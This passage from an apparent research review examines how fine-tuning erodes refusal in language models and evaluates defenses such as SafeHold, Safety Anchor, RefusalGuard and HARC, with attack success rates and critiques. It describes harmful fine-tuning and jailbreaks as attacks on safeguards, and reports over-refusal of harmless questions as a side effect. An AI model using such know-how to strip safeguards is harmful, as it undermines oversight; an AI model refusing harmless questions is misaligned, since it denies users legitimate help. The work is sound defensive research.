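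The low rank partly follows from how the gradient is computed. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum with one term for each token of text, so its rank can't exceed the number of tokens. A short text on any topic would therefore give a gradient with few directions. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* reports that gradients for ordinary tasks spread over many more directions than safety gradients do, which suggests that safety is different in some way. But refusals are usually shorter and more alike than ordinary answers, which could also explain the result. Comparing refusals with equally short and repetitive answers on a harmless topic would separate the two explanations.

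The overlap score also needs a baseline. Two random subspaces with $k$ and $m$ directions in a space of $d$ dimensions have an expected overlap of $\max(k,m)/d$. If both contain 20 directions out of 4,096, the expected overlap is 0.005, so a score of 0.85 is far above chance. If the average gradient spans 3,500 dimensions, the expected overlap is 0.85, so the same score is no higher than chance.

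Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem on why the repair is fast. They assume that the curvature of the loss has a largest value $\ell$ and an effective rank $r$, and that the gradient stays large as long as the loss is above its minimum, to a degree set by a constant $\mu$. The number of steps needed to bring the loss within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum $\mathcal{L}^{*}$ is then

$$t = O\!\left(r\,\frac{\ell}{\mu}\,\log\frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^{*}}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

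The formula doesn't depend on model size, and Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes. But the standard analysis of gradient descent under the same conditions gives the same expression without the factor $r$. That expression is also independent of model size, so the low rank doesn't make the predicted recovery any faster. The theorem also covers only the loss on the safety example, so it doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse anything else.

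An editing experiment by Zhang and colleagues is more persuasive. They kept only the top 20 directions of the safety gradient in each matrix, scaled them up and added them to the eroded weights, which restored safety to its earlier level. *LSSF* (2026) describes a related repair that subtracts the weights of a harmfully fine-tuned model from those of the safe one, extracts a low-rank part of the difference and adds it to the model that needs repair. So changing only a few directions can be enough to restore refusals.

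But low rank resolves the conflict with the replay theory only if the *damage* is also confined to a few directions and the repair covers them. In the earlier example, the head scores prompts by $h_1 + k h_2$. The collapsed examples don't determine $k$, so training on them doesn't change it. If fine-tuning only shifted the threshold and left $k$ at 0, one example can move the threshold back, and the head will sort new prompts as well as it did before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning also changed $k$, no number of collapsed examples will correct it. The image classifiers had to learn boundaries for many new classes between the old ones, so their heads could go wrong in many more ways.

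Experiments with LoRA can't properly test whether the damage is low-rank, since LoRA limits its rank from the start. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the weight directions that matter for safety also matter for other skills. A low-rank repair is still possible, because a few directions can serve several purposes, but it is less certain to leave those other skills unharmed.

The repair also may not have put the refusal boundary back where it was. In all 12 fine-tuning conditions and all three models of the main experiment, the repaired model had a lower ASR than the original model had before any fine-tuning. Mistral's ASR was 23.6% before fine-tuning and between 15.5% and 22.8% after the repair. One refusal example seems to have moved the boundary past its old position, so that the model refuses more. The replay theory would predict a misplaced boundary when the store of examples is this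 small. The tests on database queries and mathematics are too far from the boundary to show any harm from this shift. Testing the model on harmless questions that sound alarming would show whether the one example restored the old rule or replaced it with a stricter one.

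## What do attempts to protect refusal show about what was lost?

Defenses that keep a model refusing during fine-tuning offer another test of what fine-tuning damages. If fine-tuning breaks only the readout, holding the model's outputs in place should be enough to preserve refusal. If the features drift, holding hidden states in place should help. The test is imperfect because a penalty on outputs changes the weights of every trainable layer, and a penalty on hidden states can also preserve the outputs.

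### Holding the outputs in place

Tian and colleagues found that harm was still decodable in models that had stopped refusing, and they designed a defense on the output side. SafeHold is meant for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. The company picks eight harmful requests $s_i$ in advance and records $q_i$, the original model's probabilities for the first token of each answer. It also writes one fixed refusal $y$ with $K$ tokens. Training then minimizes

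$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \frac{0.6}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\text{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q_i) - \frac{1}{8K}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p(y_c \mid s_i, y_{<c})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}$ is the usual loss on the customer's data, and $p_i$ is the current first-token distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The middle term anchors the opening of the answer, and the last term trains the complete refusal. Neither term includes hidden states.

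The team fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples and tested them on three sets of requests for malicious code.

| Tian and colleagues: training | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Original models | 52.0% |
| Harmful data, no defense | 95.1% |
| With first-token anchoring | 71.9% |
| With anchoring and the refusal's first token | 61.7% |
| With complete refusals, no anchoring | 43.3% |
| With anchoring and complete refusals (SafeHold) | 23.1% |

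SafeHold cut the average attack success rate (ASR) by 72 percentage points, and its two parts together worked better than either part alone in all 15 combinations of model and test. Training on the later tokens of the refusal explains the whole difference between 61.7% and 23.1%. That fits the earlier finding that a fine-tuned coding model often began to refuse and then complied.

But SafeHold did more than preserve the original behavior. Its ASR is less than half that of the original models, so it must have taught them to refuse some malicious code that they used to write. The average ASR also fell from 36.3% to 23.1% between the 300th and 600th updates, while the models went through the harmful examples a second time. A defense that retrains refusal faster than the data erode it could succeed whichever part of the model was failing. The models did not simply learn to refuse everything,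 since they refused 2.7% of harmless questions that sound alarming, compared with 4.3% for the original models and 59.0% without a defense.

The exact margins should be treated with some caution. With anchoring alone, the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B was 76.7% at a penalty weight of 0.6, 47.2% at 1.5 and 92.4% at 3.0. A stronger penalty should not undo the benefit like this if anchoring works in a simple way. Each result also comes from a single random seed, and the default weight for the refusal term is the one that scored best on these same tests.

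Although SafeHold constrains outputs, it also reduced the change in the model's features. The harmfulness direction rotated by an average of 20.4° with SafeHold and 54.4° without it. SafeHold's success therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning would otherwise have left the features unchanged. The smaller rotation also doesn't show that SafeHold preserved information that would otherwise have been lost, because refit probes could still separate harmful from benign prompts in the three undefended models tested.

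### Anchoring hidden states near the output

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, put the constraint on hidden states instead. They run the original model on $K$ harmful requests $x_k$ and record the last layer's hidden state at the end of each prompt. During fine-tuning they penalize any movement away from those states:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert h(x_k) - h_{\text{original}}(x_k)\rVert^2$$

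The main experiments use eight requests and a $\lambda$ of 50. Holding this hidden state in place also holds the first-token probabilities in place, as in the last-layer patching experiment. The method therefore acts much like the anchoring term in SafeHold, even though it looks like a defense of features.

When 10% of the training data was harmful, the penalty lowered Llama-3.1-8B's share of harmful answers from 70.7% to 5.7%, averaged over four tasks. With DeepAlign, a defense that directly constrains output token probabilities, the share was 25.1%. Using a single recorded request protected the model about as well as using eight.

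Lu and colleagues also moved the penalty to earlier layers, which comes closer to testing features. On one of the four tasks, the undefended model gave harmful answers to 67.8% of requests. The rate was 76.8% with the penalty at layer 2 and fell gradually to 55.9% with the penalty at layer 30. It dropped to 5.8% only when the penalty was at layer 32, the last layer. Lu and colleagues conclude that the layers above the penalty rebuild the harmful answer. This resembles the layer-freezing experiment on the same model, where refusal still failed above the frozen layers.

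The penalty may also have failed at earlier layers because it covers only eight requests and has to generalize to all the others. Generalizing is easy in the last layer, because the hidden state there mainly determines the next token and most refusals open in the same way. The team found that other harmful requests lay much closer to a recorded state in that layer than harmless ones did, with average squared distances of about 2.5 and 6.8. In a middle layer, the hidden state also carries the topic of the request, so holding it in place for a question about bombs may do little to hold it in place for one about fraud. Testing the models on the eight recorded requests would help check this explanation. If the models complied even with those, the later layers must have overridden the constraint.

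Limiting total drift didn't work either. In a separate experiment, the average distance of the hidden states from their original positions stayed near 35 between steps 120 and 480, while the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%. This is evidence against judging damage by distance, but the features could still have moved in a harmful direction without getting further from their original positions.

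### When two teams test the same defenses

Both teams tested two older defenses, Vaccine and Lisa. Vaccine prepares a model to withstand disturbances to its hidden states before fine-tuning, and Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data. Tian and colleagues also tested Safety Anchor. The two columns report results from different test requests and judges.

| Defense | Harmful answers, Lu and colleagues | ASR, Tian and colleagues |
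|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% | 95.1% |
| Vaccine | 62.5% | 93.9% |
| Lisa | 52.5% | 47.4% |
| Safety Anchor | 5.7% | 73.1% |
| SafeHold | not tested | 23.1% |

Safety Anchor was by far the best method in one comparison but did much worse than Lisa in the other. The second comparison was a harsher test, with only harmful data, a learning rate 20 times as high, and requests for malicious code. The share of harmful data alone may not explain the reversal, because Safety Anchor kept harmful answers below 10% when Lu and colleagues raised that share to 30%.

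Safety Anchor's average attack success rate of 73.1% is close to the 71.9% that SafeHold's anchoring term reached alone under the same conditions. The first-token results suggest that both methods may fail because they mainly protect the opening of the answer. That protection should fail when the training data teach the model to abandon a refusal after it has begun. The match is only approximate, since the two methods sometimes differed by more than 40 points on individual models.

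### Protecting the refusal directions

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, make the strongest claim that lost refusals come from damaged features. They extract a *refusal cone* from the original model, a small set of directions at one layer whose combinations with non-negative weights produce refusals. Let the columns of $B_0$ be $k$ perpendicular unit vectors that span this cone, and let $B_t$ be the same for a fine-tuned model. For the hidden state $h$ of a harmful prompt, their three measures can be written as

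$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\lVert B_0^{\top}h\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}, \qquad \text{cone drift} = 1-\frac{1}{k}\lVert B_0^{\top}B_t\rVert_*, \qquad \text{interference} = \frac{\lVert B_0^{\top}\Delta h\rVert}{\lVert\Delta h\rVert}$$

Directional drift is a fall in alignment, meaning that less of the prompt's hidden state now lies within the space of refusal directions. Cone drift measures how far that space itself has turned. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ adds up the cosines of the angles between the old and new spaces, and the score is 0 if the spaces coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular. Interference estimates how much of the next training step's effect on the hidden state, $\Delta h$, falls within the refusal directions.

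The defense freezes all the model's weights and trains small edits to its hidden states. It penalizes the squared length of the part of each edit that lies within the original refusal directions, but doesn't penalize edits in any other direction.

| Asif and Amiri: Llama-3.1-8B | Before | Trained without penalty | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Cone drift | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
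| Interference | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| ASR | 7% | 41% | 12% |

The best evidence for their account is that ASR fell each time they strengthened the penalty. As they raised its weight in five steps from 0 to 0.5, ASR fell from 41% to 7%, while a utility score fell from 0.781 to 0.749. Protecting a few directions evidently protects refusal, at least for this kind of fine-tuning.

The headline comparison is less informative about the cause. After training on ten harmful examples, ASR on three tests was 69% to 75% with LoRA and 0.9% to 2.0% with RefusalGuard. But only LoRA changes the model's weights, so the penalty isn't the only difference between the two methods. The same applies to the benign fine-tuning results. After training on medical questions, ASR was 33% to 38% with LoRA and 4% to 5% with RefusalGuard, which lowered accuracy on the medical task by less than 2 points.

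The alignment measure ignores sign, so a hidden state that points directly against refusal scores as high as one that points toward it. The starting value of 0.91 is also surprisingly high. It would mean that the refusal directions, apparently four of them, hold 83% of the squared length of a vector with about four thousand entries. These directions may partly capture something that all prompts share. A control that penalized four other prominent directions would show whether the protection is specific to refusal or comes from restricting the edits at all.

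Even if the account is right, it doesn't imply that the model forgets how to represent harm, which is the kind of representation forgetting that matters most for monitoring. Asif and Amiri track directions that produce refusals, and a model can represent harm along a separate direction. If we divide representation from readout at the layer where the model first encodes harm, their cone of refusal directions belongs to the readout, and RefusalGuard protects the readout by constraining hidden states.

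Hossain and colleagues also penalized changes in hidden states when they fine-tuned the safety classifier Granite Guardian. Their penalty uses Fisher weights, so it is larger for changes along directions to which the model's outputs are more sensitive. With the penalty, benign training no longer caused the reported collapse of the model's features. This is only weak evidence about harm features in particular, because a model that avoids a general collapse will keep many abilities at once.

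### Training harm and refusal to go together

If fine-tuning breaks the link between recognizing harm and refusing, one could try to strengthen that link in advance. In HARC, Chua and colleagues train a model so that harmful prompts activate both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction. With $h_{\text{inst}}$ as the hidden state at the end of the instruction and $h_{\text{post}}$ as the one at the end of the chat template, the loss for a harmful prompt is

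$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0,\, m-\cos(h_{\text{inst}},v_{\text{harm}})\big)+\max\big(0,\, m-\cos(h_{\text{post}},v_{\text{refuse}})\big)$$

where $m$ is the activation the model has to reach. For harmless prompts, the loss penalizes any positive activation. Similar terms apply to the first 32 tokens of the answer. Training also includes ordinary refusals of harmful requests and a KL term that keeps answers to harmless requests close to the original.

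In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions had been nearly perpendicular in the late layers. After training, they were much more closely aligned in layers 25 to 28, where the team applied the loss, and in the layers above. The average ASR of four *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around refusals, fell from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. Both models also refused fewer harmless questions than before.

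One jailbreak, which disguises requests as programming tasks, still succeeded 29% of the time against Llama after training, down from 35%. Before training, its prompts activated neither the harm direction nor the refusal direction. Strengthening the link between harm and refusal can't help much when the model doesn't represent a request as harmful.

It is less clear whether the training linked the harm signal to the refusal signal. The loss adds two separate terms, and neither requires the first signal to cause the second. Ordinary training on the same prompts and refusals lowered ASR to 15.7% in Llama and 25.7% in Qwen, which is most of the improvement. Its main drawback was that the models refused 24% and 34% of harmless questions that sound alarming, compared with about 3% under HARC. HARC's other terms therefore mostly improved the model's ability to distinguish these questions from harmful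 requests, and the KL term may account for part of that gain.

Chua and colleagues built HARC to resist jailbreaks, not fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples broke it. They suggest that a change confined to two directions is easy to undo. In other studies, undefended models lost their refusals after ten to a hundred examples, but the settings differ too much to show whether HARC slowed the loss. HARC's coupling of harm and refusal would also make it harder to diagnose what the model had lost. Once the two share a direction, a probe for one will respond to the other, so a drop in its accuracy could mean the loss of either.

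### Methods from continual learning

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum and colleagues tested whether standard continual-learning methods, which are designed to reduce forgetting, also protect refusal. They compared replay, penalties on weight changes, and merging the old and new models. They fine-tuned three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, sentiment classification and code, using both benign data and data that included harmful examples. The continual-learning methods consistently produced lower attack success rates than ordinary fine-tuning.

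The most successful method was dark experience replay, which stores the old model's logits along with the old examples and trains the new model to reproduce them. This fits the theory that a few stored examples preserve features more easily than outputs. Stored logits record how the old model ranked every possible token, so each example constrains the readout much more than an ordinary label, which specifies only the correct token. When the stored logits cover every token of a refusal, the method does roughly what SafeHold's two terms do together. Its success is therefore compatible with readout forgetting, even though the method is based on a diagnosis of forgetting in general.

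How well a penalty on weight changes protects refusal depends on which changes it penalizes. Lu and colleagues kept a model's weights at a nearly constant distance from the original, 0.90 at step 60 and 0.88 at step 600, but the share of harmful answers still rose from 8% to 73%. Benign training moved the weights more than twice as far. Evidently, a small change in the weights can remove refusal, which is consistent with the theory that suppressing a behavior takes much less movement than erasing the features behind it.

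### Removing the ability to answer

A defense can also lower the attack success rate without preserving recognition or refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, *pruning* weights that generate harmful content, which means setting them to zero, reduced the harmfulness score after benign fine-tuning from 0.300 to 0.036. The pruned model could fail to recognize a harmful request and try to comply, yet still produce nothing dangerous. Circuit Breakers, one of the methods that Asif and Amiri compared with RefusalGuard, works partly this way, because it diverts the hidden states behind harmful answers and can leave the output incoherent.

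Attack success rates can't distinguish between these possibilities, and published refusal rates don't always help. In the RefusalGuard results, the refusal rate and the attack success rate add up to 100% in nearly every row, including those for Circuit Breakers. The scoring seems to count every answer that isn't a successful attack as a refusal, so an incoherent reply would be counted the same as a clear refusal.

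The same problem affects the defenses that do aim at recognition or refusal. SafeHold may work because it keeps adding safety training, and RefusalGuard may work because it limits what the model can learn from harmful data. Also, most tests used models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. HARC still reduced jailbreaks in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, but that doesn't show that defenses against fine-tuning would work as well at that size.

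These results would better show what was lost if researchers applied the earlier measurements to defended models. They could fine-tune copies of one model on the same data, each with a different defense, until all had the same ASR. They would then refit a harm probe on each copy, ask the model directly whether each request is harmful, and count coherent refusals separately from failed attempts to answer. A pruned model might misjudge a harmful request as harmless and still be unable to write the answer. If an output constraint had preserved the old readout, patching in the original model's hidden states from harmful prompts should make the defended model refuse, while patching in states from harmless prompts should not.
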